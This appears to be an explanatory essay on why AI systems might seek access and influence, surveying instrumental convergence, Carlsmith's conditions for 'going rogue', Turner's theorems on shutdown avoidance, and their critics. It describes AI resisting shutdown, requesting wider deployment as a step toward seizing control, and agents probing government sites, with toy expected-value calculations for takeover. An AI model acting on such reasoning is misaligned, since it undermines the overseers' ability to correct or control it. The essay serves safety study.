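# Why AI systems might seek wider access and influence, and how they could gain it through persuasion and control of information

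## What it means for an AI system to seek access and influence

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, have asked since at least the 2000s whether a capable AI system would try to gain power over its surroundings. Early discussions often involved a machine that breaks into computers and takes what it needs. A system could also gain power with people's permission. Companies and governments decide every day how much data, money and responsibility to give their AI systems, and increasingly ask those systems for advice.

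Suppose a firm uses an AI system to advise on purchasing. A manager signs every order, the orders go out late, and she asks the system what to do. It recommends that the firm let it approve orders under $10,000 by itself, and adds that a competitor already does this. The advice may well be right. Waiting for her signature may be what delays the orders, and a human consultant with nothing to gain could have recommended the same change. But a system with an aim of its own, which it could pursue better with a budget and fewer checks, would also have reason to recommend it. If the manager asks for the reasoning, she gets more text from the same source, so she can't tell whether the advice is sound, self-serving or both.

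### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing its actions as it goes. GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, describes agents in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) as systems that create content and also "operate autonomously to accomplish complex tasks". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a stricter concept, "agentic planning", in which a system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, meets this definition, but a system that writes a business plan on request does not, unless it chooses its words to promote its own objective.

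Carlsmith's further condition is strategic awareness, since planning alone doesn't make a system worrying. The system has to model the world well enough to predict, for example, what would happen if it had access to more computing power, and it has to use such predictions in its plans. AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks this awareness because it models only the game of Go.

Most of today's agents run on a language model. A developer trains a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, then adjusts it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a reward signal scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To run the model as an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that gives it a task and a set of tools, carries out the actions the model writes, feeds back the results and repeats. *Artificial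 Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, mentions an early example, Auto-GPT, which connected the chatbot ChatGPT to the internet and other tools.

Access means whatever people allow an AI system to reach or use, such as data, software, money, computing power, users and official procedures. Influence is the ability to change what people or institutions believe or do, whether or not anyone granted that ability. A bookkeeping agent may have access to every account in a firm without influencing anyone. A chatbot with no tools may still change how a finance minister thinks about the budget. A system usually gains both access and influence through deployment, which means putting a trained model to work, either within its developer's organization or for outside users.

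A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble that would interfere with the things they care about. Permission to spend money could likewise be an instrumental goal for an AI system.

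Misalignment is a gap between what a system aims at and what its developers or users intend. Bales and colleagues describe a program whose developers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer in circles, collecting points, instead of winning the race. A system can easily be misaligned without seeking influence, as this program was, though the two problems can occur together.

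Carlsmith says a system has objectives, in the sense that matters here, if it behaves enough like a planner that treating it as one gives good forecasts. Meeting this test does not imply that the system is conscious or has feelings, and Bales and colleagues are explicit that the argument for concern assumes neither consciousness nor humanlike desires. Talk of a system's aims and wants can still mislead, because people will describe even a vending machine as thinking, and Bostrom warns that they are just as quick to read human motives into machines that have none.

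### Granted, incidental and sought influence

AI systems can come by influence in three quite different ways, and arguments about AI often run them together.

People grant AI systems some access and influence because the systems are useful. Bales and colleagues expect that humans might voluntarily hand over significant power for this reason, and give the example of militaries that let AI control drones. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what the AI does. He said the department no longer has the resources after staff and budget cuts. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wants the tools to do the work and then report back, under continuous monitoring and with "minimal privileges". In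 Rojas's account, a shortage of staff was enough to justify more autonomy, without any AI system arguing for it. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the US border agency, disagreed and favoured keeping humans in the loop.

Other influence is a by-product of the task. For example, an agent that condenses 3,000 public comments into one page for a regulator would determine which objections the regulator sees, even if its only aim were a short summary. The stakes can be much higher. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes software that would draw up options for military strikes. A commander may make every decision but choose only from the options the software produced.

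An AI system seeks influence when it pursues influence as a means to its own ends. Researchers call this power-seeking, and it includes efforts to gain or keep control over resources and people. Carlsmith distinguishes it from other dangers by comparing it with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an agent that seeks power would work against the people who try to correct it. A system that doesn't seek power can still do a great deal of harm, but Carlsmith thinks people can contain that harm more easily because the system won't fight to keep whatever power it has.

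These kinds of influence differ in why they came about, which is rarely obvious. If the purchasing manager approves the change, the firm has granted the authority, whether the system recommended it to benefit the firm or to benefit itself. A single memo isn't enough to tell which, but a pattern of behaviour might help. An honest adviser should recommend a smaller role for itself when the facts call for one, and should recommend a rival vendor's product just as strongly if it has the same record. If a system kept favouring its own expansion in such cases, that would be some evidence that it was seeking influence. It wouldn't be proof, because a model trained on a lot of enthusiastic writing about automation might do the same without any such aim.

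Incidents are hard to classify for the same reason. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a disclosure by OpenAI about its agents' conduct towards US government sites. An agent might do such things because it was blocked while collecting data for an assigned task, or because it wanted access it could use later, and the list of targets is consistent with both explanations.

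### How much access agents have in 2026

Large companies are giving AI agents more work. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40 percent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year before. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, August 2026).

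Some companies have pulled back on how far they let agents act unsupervised. In an August survey by the technology site VentureBeat, 56 percent of respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents said they let certain changes to live software go ahead on automated checks alone, or were building towards this within a year. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, notes that the July figure was 75 percent. A fall of 19 points in a month is so steep that it may partly reflect a change in who answered, as well as a change in companies' views. Even so, more than half is a lot for a practice that removes human review altogether.

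AI can be widely used without being used heavily. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms use some kind of AI, but executives' own use averaged only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on jobs or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The survey dates from early 2026 and covers AI in general, so it may miss much of what agents have done since.

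Among governments, the largest figures for AI use come from the US military. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial AI models. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it by September 2026, and that about half a million used generative AI almost every day. Roughly 80,000 people in the department had used such tools when the second Trump administration began. Officials plan to put the most advanced models on the secret and top-secret networks as well. The counts are rough, and Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher figure from a senior official in the same week.

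Staff also build their own agents on the platform. Harper puts the number at 100,000 as of earlier in the year. Defense One's later page, *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, gives a figure of more than half a million, but Google, which sells the tool, sponsored that page. These counts tell us little about what each agent may do. A smaller figure from the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, is more informative. Nearly 200 agents already run autonomously there, according to the agency's chief information officer, as reported by Konkel (2026) in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*.

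The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan of these governments. Its Cabinet has approved a strategy to use AI agents to transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the companies that have joined the shared platform. The transformation is still a target. In August the work was at the stage of a workshop for just over 100 federal officials, according to *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (webindia123, 2026). Estonia plans to issue digital identities to AI agents so that the state can track the decisions they make, according to *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (Aldane, 2026).

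Nearly all of this access was granted, and none of the figures measures whether any system sought it. They do suggest that an agent that wanted a wider role in 2026 would find many organisations already looking for reasons to give it one.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that AI systems might seek access and influence predates today's agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took explicit steps to prevent it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer play chess. In 2012 Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental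 ones. He objected to the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, when the behaviour may only be a useful means to a goal. In 2021 Carlsmith applied the argument to systems that people would have commercial and political reasons to build and deploy. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later at more than 10 percent. In 2024 Bales and colleagues listed a number of objections. Ben Goertzel argues that the goals that matter are the ones developers actually give their systems, which may be nothing like a random draw from all possible goals. Eric Drexler argues that people can build advanced AI with no goals of the relevant kind. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so researchers can look for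 the predicted behaviour in working products.

An AI system that starts as a useful adviser would need four things to gain lasting power with people's permission. It would need a motive, some reason for wider access to serve its ends. It would also need a justification that decision-makers accept. Rivalry is an obvious candidate, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, where competition between the United States and China speeds up deployment. The system would then have to persuade those decision-makers or shape their choice through the information that reaches them, which can work without any argument. Finally, its influence would have to become authority that people could not easily take back. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, because a model that changes minds in an experiment may have no motive to use that skill.

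## Why many goals give a reason to gain resources and influence

The best-known explanation of why an AI system might want influence assumes only that the system has some goal and is good at working out what would help achieve it, not that anyone gave it a desire for power. Omohundro and Bostrom both start from this minimal assumption, and their critics doubt that it can predict much.

### From a goal to a reason for seeking resources

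Omohundro (2013) works through the example of the chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The robot's only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. It chooses between actions by comparing their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. It resists being switched off because a future in which it is unplugged scores very low. If it believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in its goal counts against murder. It would also play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that the harmless-looking chess goal motivates breaking into computers and robbing banks.

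The chess robot has no goal that would hold it back, even though it isn't hostile to people. Omohundro's remedy is therefore to build in concern for others and back it up with laws. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that other people hold. The goal of winning at chess doesn't favour theft over trade, so the robot would use whichever got it more resources for less effort.

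Unlike this robot, real AI systems might not weigh everything by a single score. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that they eventually would, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and a system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove such flaws. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical of this kind of argument, but he assumes expected-utility reasoning in his own analysis because it is standard in the field.

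Bostrom turned the chess example into a general claim. A convergent instrumental goal is one that would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue it. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. Even a goal that sounds easy to finish might give an agent some of these instrumental goals. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to keep checking the count, as long as checking had no downside that mattered to it and it had nothing better to do.

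Bostrom's list doesn't include influence over people. As Tarsney notes, power plays little explicit part in Omohundro's or Bostrom's original paper, and later writers grouped the various goals under that name. Influence is a natural extension of the list, because an agent that can change a finance department's decisions can in effect use money it doesn't own.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, including counting grains of sand or calculating the decimals of pi. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is his answer to the objection that a system clever enough to plan how to gain resources and influence would also see that it shouldn't. He draws support from David Hume, who thought that a belief about what is good can't move anyone to act without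 some desire. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an excellent planner might lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which ones developers will actually produce. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Both versions rule out only the idea that intelligence guarantees good values. Under either one, ordinary training could still usually give capable systems decent goals.

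### From useful to likely to catastrophic

Bostrom's definition moves quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, slows this down by separating three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
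- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Few people dispute Goal Realization, but Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument first needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one view, it means making the goal more likely to be achieved.

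Thorstad's main example against the inference to Goal Pursuit is that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it. The money would help with many of his goals, but he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's robot does rob a bank, which is consistent with Thorstad's example because the robot cares about nothing except chess. Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on what else it cares about and how strongly, and Bostrom's premises don't specify this.

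Tarsney offers a partial defence in response to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. If we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we have no more reason to expect a built-in aversion to power than a built-in attraction to it, so on balance the agent might still lean towards options that give it more power. This is a fair point about agents we know nothing about, but we know something about the preferences of AI systems, because developers choose the training data and reject models that behave badly. Ben Garfinkel, another critic, compares ignoring this to reasoning that a car probably won't work because most arrangements of car parts don't. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

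Agents may also want different kinds of power. Tarsney contrasts an agent that finds most outcomes close to ideal, and mainly wants protection against a few disasters, with one that finds most outcomes close to worthless, and wants the means to bring about the few it likes. An AI system of the first kind might press hard for a guarantee against deletion but show no interest in a bigger budget, which would be hard to predict from knowing only that it "sought power".

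Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because it concerns how far an agent would go to gain power. Thorstad is glad to receive a monthly salary, a modest form of power, but few people would rob a bank to get more, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state seeking power needn't destroy all its rivals, as it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. But states are also restrained by fear of retaliation, and an AI system that no one could punish would have no such reason to hold back. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to matter most for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would tempt most of them unless they already had very good prospects or the attempt had very serious downsides.

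Thorstad may be setting the bar too high in two respects. First, there could be danger even if only a narrow range of agents behave this way. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Second, an agent could be dangerous without wanting a catastrophe from the start. Carlsmith observes in his 2024 post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that an AI takeover, like many human bids for power, could begin with a desire for only somewhat more freedom or resources, or somewhat better odds of survival. An AI system that wants a wider role in a ministry fits Goal Pursuit, and it may have no plans beyond that.

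### Understanding a goal and being moved by it

People who expect AI systems to seek power to a catastrophic degree often argue that developers will soon deploy misaligned agents, and that such agents will seek power on that scale. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that this weight hardly matters.

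Thorstad describes several real cases of training that went wrong. One agent earned reward when few tomatoes looked dry, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but in places with plenty of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad also discusses an imaginary case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

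Thorstad thinks language models make the step from these cases to catastrophe less plausible. The tomato agent had only a crude score to guide it, whereas a language model can take an instruction in ordinary words and already knows a lot about what people mean by it. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused on moral grounds. It also rejected hoarding keys. He expects errors like those in the earlier cases to become rarer as training covers more situations, and says no known example comes close to the degree of error that the argument for catastrophe requires.

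Thorstad's test shows that GPT-4o understood the norm, but a system can understand a norm without being moved by it, just as a fraudster can explain why fraud is wrong. A system that wanted power would also have good reason to give the answer GPT-4o gave, and Thorstad accepts elsewhere in the paper that such a system would gain little by revealing its plans. One chat about an imaginary situation is weak evidence in any case.

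The reply doesn't fully restore the original argument, though. If a model can understand what a user meant by an instruction, developers no longer have to express human values as a formula, which weakens one of the main reasons to expect wildly wrong goals. It is still uncertain whether training also makes the model act on what it understands, including when it believes no one is watching, and settling that requires evidence about how training works and how models behave.

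### When seeking influence pays

Even an agent with a suitable goal won't always find it worthwhile to seek influence. In his February 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith admits that his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence. The essay sets out conditions for "going rogue," his term for seeking power in ways that people didn't intend and would object to.

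Carlsmith's agency conditions build on the planning and strategic awareness described in his 2021 report. The system must also stick to its plans long enough to carry them out, and it must consider seeking power when it searches for plans. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a system might fail to consider this. It might be like most employees, who have never considered embezzling from their firm and would dismiss the idea if they did. Or it might be like a sociopath who has never thought of robbing an elderly neighbour but would like the plan as soon as it came to mind. It would be unwise to rely on a very intelligent system to keep overlooking a plan it would like.

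The motivation conditions are that the system cares about some outcome in the world, and does so over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system asked to help a company grow over five years has plenty of time for this, but one with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers for extra processing power, even if that would be useful.

The incentive condition is that going rogue must look better to the system, all things considered, than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who thinks she has a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million from her company. If it works, she'll have to leave her old life and live under a false identity. Her decision depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she dreads getting caught.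 An AI system would weigh the same kinds of considerations.

Carlsmith expects future AI agents to meet, or nearly meet, the agency and motivation conditions because companies want systems that can carry out long, complicated projects. He is less sure about incentives. He thinks earlier writers could ignore them because they imagined a system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. Such a system wouldn't need to worry about failure, and if it had scruples about one method it could pick another, so even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to motivate a takeover. If takeover is difficult or risky, the details of the employee's decision matter again.

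Suppose an AI system has no moral objection to either complying with its operators or trying to seize control. In this example, with invented numbers, complying is worth 0.4 to the system, a successful seizure is worth 1, and a failed one is worth 0. If p is the chance of success, the expected value of an attempt is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which equals p. Trying to seize control is therefore worth more than complying only if the chance of success is above 40 percent.

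Now suppose that the system can also ask for wider deployment. If its operators agree, its position improves to 0.5. If they refuse, it loses 0.02 because they trust it a little less, which leaves it with 0.38. With q as the chance that they agree, asking pays when

0.5q + 0.38(1 − q) > 0.4

which simplifies to 0.12q > 0.02, so q has to be above one in six, or about 17 percent. The prize is much smaller than full control, but the system risks very little to get it.

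Being able to ask also makes seizure less attractive. If the operators are equally likely to agree or refuse, asking is worth 0.44 on average, and seizure is better only if its chance of success is above 44 percent.

### Permission compared with force

The two thresholds differ mainly because the consequences of failure differ. A system that tries to take control and fails may lose everything, whereas one that asks for a bigger role and is refused carries on much as before and can ask again later.

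Scruples also discourage force more than they discourage asking. Suppose training has given the system an aversion to theft and deception that takes 0.3 off the value of a successful seizure. Success is then worth 0.7, and the threshold rises from 40 to about 57 percent. The threshold for an honest request stays at 17 percent because asking involves neither theft nor deception. A short deadline is also less of an obstacle to asking. The system with ten minutes to finish its coding task can still ask for more computing power. Asking is also easy to think of, and people want a helpful assistant to do it when it lacks what it needs.

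Readers debated this comparison in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. One commenter argued that violent takeover is a poor strategy even for an AI system that doesn't share human values, because war is wasteful and other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist. A system that wanted paperclips could instead campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a huge number of them. Another commenter replied that lawful methods could also end in disaster, since AI systems might spread an ideology that persuades people to submit to them, or lobby for laws that let their factories overheat the oceans. The first commenter conceded that the argument didn't cover a peaceful, voluntary handover of control by people.

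The costs of war are a reason to expect less violence from AI systems, but they don't make influence less useful. They may lead a system to seek influence through trade, lobbying and advice instead.

Relying on permission has drawbacks for the system, because people can refuse, watch how it uses what they grant, and take it back. While those checks work, a system that wants a wider role has reason to be useful, and the arrangement may suit everyone. In the example, a successful request even makes the system safer at first, because complying is now worth 0.5 and a seizure is the better option only if its chance of success is above 50 percent.

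But wider deployment can also make a seizure easier. Suppose it raises the chance of success from 10 percent to 60 percent. Before the request, seizing control would have been a worse option than complying. After wider deployment, it is worth 0.6, against 0.5 for continuing to comply. A system that planned this far ahead would value the operators' agreement at 0.6 rather than 0.5, and would find it worth asking even if the chance of a "yes" were only about 9 percent. Its request could be word for word the same as that of a system with no further plans. Bostrom similarly warns against relying on cooperation that serves some other goal, because it may stop as soon as the agent's situation changes.

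### What weakens the incentive

Modest goals weaken the reason to seek power, provided that seeking it carries some risk. Consider a system that wants a single paperclip and is already 99.9 percent sure it has made one. Suppose taking over the world would let it check until it was 99.99 percent sure, but a failed attempt would destroy the paperclip. Even a 1 percent chance of failure would far outweigh the extra certainty. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources only because doing so puts nothing it values at risk.

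Other interests can also outweigh the reason to seek power. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the next week with family. Taking over the world would require a month of hacking and construction, so this person would much rather stay home.

Systems with short-term goals have less time to gain power and use it. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the unlimited future, and many useful jobs are short. But he warns that a system could acquire long-term goals by accident, for example if it took its training in harmlessness to include preventing harm in the distant future. Short-term goals also do little to discourage a system from making a request that someone can approve in a minute.

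An aversion to certain methods works best when the system has few methods to choose from. The usual worry is that a clever system will find a plan that technically obeys a prohibition, such as misleading people in a way that doesn't meet its own definition of lying. Carlsmith thinks this may be manageable if developers can instil a broad set of aversions, including one to doing anything people would disapprove of at the time. But developers can't make the system averse to gaining every kind of power, because an AI system that runs a company has to win customers and negotiate for resources. The aversion must apply only to the kinds of power they didn't intend it to gain, and it is hard to decide whether that includes authority the system requests from its own board.

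Competition also weakens the incentive to seize control. Tarsney points out that in a world like today's, even the most powerful can't hope for anything like absolute power, and pursuing power is risky and closes off other good options. Convergence then predicts relatively little about what an agent will do. Competition has much less effect on the incentive to ask for a somewhat larger role, since that doesn't require beating every rival.

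Finally, some goals take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, compares such goals to hunger. Almost anyone will lie or steal if that is the only way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can eat without lying or stealing. If a system mainly wants a high score on each task, developers could promise it nearly the highest score as long as they don't catch it undermining their control, and reserve a small bonus for good work.

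In the example, this raises the value of complying. If complying gives the system 99 percent of what it wants, seizing control is the better choice only when it is more than 99 percent likely to succeed. The system also has to believe the promise. If it thinks there is only an 80 percent chance that the developers will keep it, the threshold falls to about 79 percent.

The proposal depends on finding out what a system wants, which has proved difficult. When the post's author offered Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a choice of small rewards, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. Satisfying a system's modest wants could also backfire if it also has ambitious ones, because only those would be left to act on. Redwood Research presents the idea as a way to get honest work out of early systems that can't yet overpower their developers, and doubts that it would restrain a vastly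 more powerful one. Even a 99 percent threshold wouldn't stop such a system if it were almost certain of success.

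## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that a wide range of goals would give an agent reason to gain resources, without showing how wide that range is. Several researchers have since tried to show this with theorems. The mathematics is sound, but each theorem describes a simplified world and makes assumptions about which goals an agent might have. Most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

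### States, actions, rewards and discounting

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a finite list of states, each a complete description of the agent's situation, such as one screen of the video game Pac-Man. In every state the agent picks an action. The current state and the action together determine how likely each possible next state is, regardless of how the agent reached the current state.

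A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away is worth half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away is worth a quarter as much. When γ is close to 1, rewards lose very little value with each step of delay.

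A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other rule would collect more discounted reward on average. Turner and colleagues prove results about optimal policies, so their agent never makes a mistake. They also treat the reward function as the agent's goal, a choice Turner later regretted.

### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they ask how well an optimal agent could do from a given state under one reward function, and then average the answer over many reward functions:

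POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward in that state, and V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could expect to collect from there. E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over an endless future into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

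Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, it averages 3/4, and with n states, it averages n/(n + 1).

An action is power-seeking relative to another action if it leads to states with more POWER. The definition describes a single choice, not the agent's character. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal guide to the paper, gives the example of a clown who gains power by stealing millions of dollars from organised crime, then gives it up by burning the money.

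Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has more POWER for most reward functions. One state has more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's futures, once we relabel the states. Here "most" means that, of all the ways to reshuffle any reward function's numbers across the states, at least as many give more POWER to the state with more options as give more to the other.

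The results also prove that preserving options tends to be optimal. When two actions lead to separate parts of the world, one part may contain a relabelled copy of the other. In that case, going to the larger part is optimal in at least as many of the reshuffles as going to the smaller one.

### Shutdown against three other outcomes

A simple example is an agent that can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three other outcomes, any of which it can keep. The agent is so patient that it cares only about where it ends up. The four outcomes have the values 10, 6, 3 and 1, in some order. Shutdown has the highest value in six of the 24 possible orders, and the agent does best by staying on in the other 18.

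The same fraction holds if the four values are independent random draws from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, and three of the four require the agent to stay on, so staying on is optimal three times in four. If 99 of 100 outcomes required it to stay on, staying on would be optimal 99 times in 100. The agent avoids shutdown because its favourite outcome probably requires staying on, not because it values survival itself.

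The chance that staying on is optimal also depends on how patient the agent is. Suppose the agent has to spend one step in a waiting state before it can reach the three outcomes. A very impatient agent compares only the next step's rewards, one for shutdown and one for waiting, so the chance that staying on is optimal is one in two. That chance rises to three in four as the agent becomes more patient. This is why Turner and colleagues state their result on shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, even though most of them are very different from the game's real score.

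More power isn't always worth the time it takes to get, so the same count doesn't simply carry over to an AI system that could ask for wider deployment. Suppose an AI adviser can bring about either of two outcomes in its present role. If it first applies for a wider role, it can bring about those two or a third. The wider role has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But applying takes time, so it is the better choice only if the adviser wants the third outcome most, which with random values happens one time in three. Turner and colleagues use a small world with these numbers to prove that seeking POWER can be a detour.

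The answer changes if the two roles lead to entirely different outcomes. If two outcomes are available only in the present role and three only in the wider one, the wider role is best three times in five. So the theorems imply that a system has reason to seek wider deployment mainly when it can't achieve its goals in its present role.

### Objections to the counting

Thorstad accepts the theorems but argues that they don't support the prediction that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. One of his objections is premise shifting, meaning that the proof supports a different claim from the one in dispute. Resistance to shutdown would make a system that already planned to disempower humanity harder to stop, but it wouldn't be evidence that the system had such a plan. And an agent with a lot of POWER, in the technical sense, is well placed to achieve its goals, which could be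 harmless ones such as saving the whales.

To bridge this gap, Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking POWER disempowers others. Premise shifting is less of a problem for a claim about wider deployment, because a system can seek a bigger role without seeking to rule anyone. But then we can't infer anything from the theorems about what the system would do with that role.

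Thorstad's Dreamland objection challenges the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with a set of states called Dreamland, which the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If nine such outcomes replace shutdown in the example above and the three on the other side remain, nine of the twelve outcomes are harmless, so the best one lies on the harmless side three times in four. The reasoning used to predict resistance to shutdown now implies that most agents will choose Dreamland.

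A defender of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but then the danger would be easy to remedy by building Dreamland and teaching agents about it. Or the defender could answer that no sophisticated agent would treat nine ways of counting sheep as nine separate chances at something wonderful. Thorstad is sympathetic to this second answer, which is the more believable one. But it gives up the original argument, because the result now depends on which differences between outcomes the agent cares about, not on how many outcomes are listed. If the agent values all nine harmless outcomes identically, they count as one, and it again prefers staying on three times in four. If it is also indifferent among the three outcomes of staying on, the odds are even.

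This makes it hard to predict from a list of new tools, users and databases that a system will seek wider deployment. A purchasing system whose only goal was to send orders out on time might have no preference between one supplier database and ten.

Thorstad calls his remaining objection the motivational inertness of involution. An involution is a reshuffle that swaps pairs of values. An agent acts on the values it has, so if it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down, even though most reshuffles of those numbers would have made it stay on. The reshuffles are informative only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

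Thorstad doubts that it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If these values were reshuffled among the four acts, a crime would have the highest value in three quarters of the arrangements. This doesn't make him likely to commit a crime, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him any more likely to. He thinks an intelligent system with a reasonable, if imperfect, education in human values would be in a similar position.

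The comparison is persuasive for values that training has shaped directly, but less so for situations that training did not cover. A developer might train a system on thousands of conversations and never test what it does with control of a budget. Many different goals could then fit the training equally well, and it is fair to ask how many of them would lead the system to keep control of the budget.

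### Imperfect and trained agents

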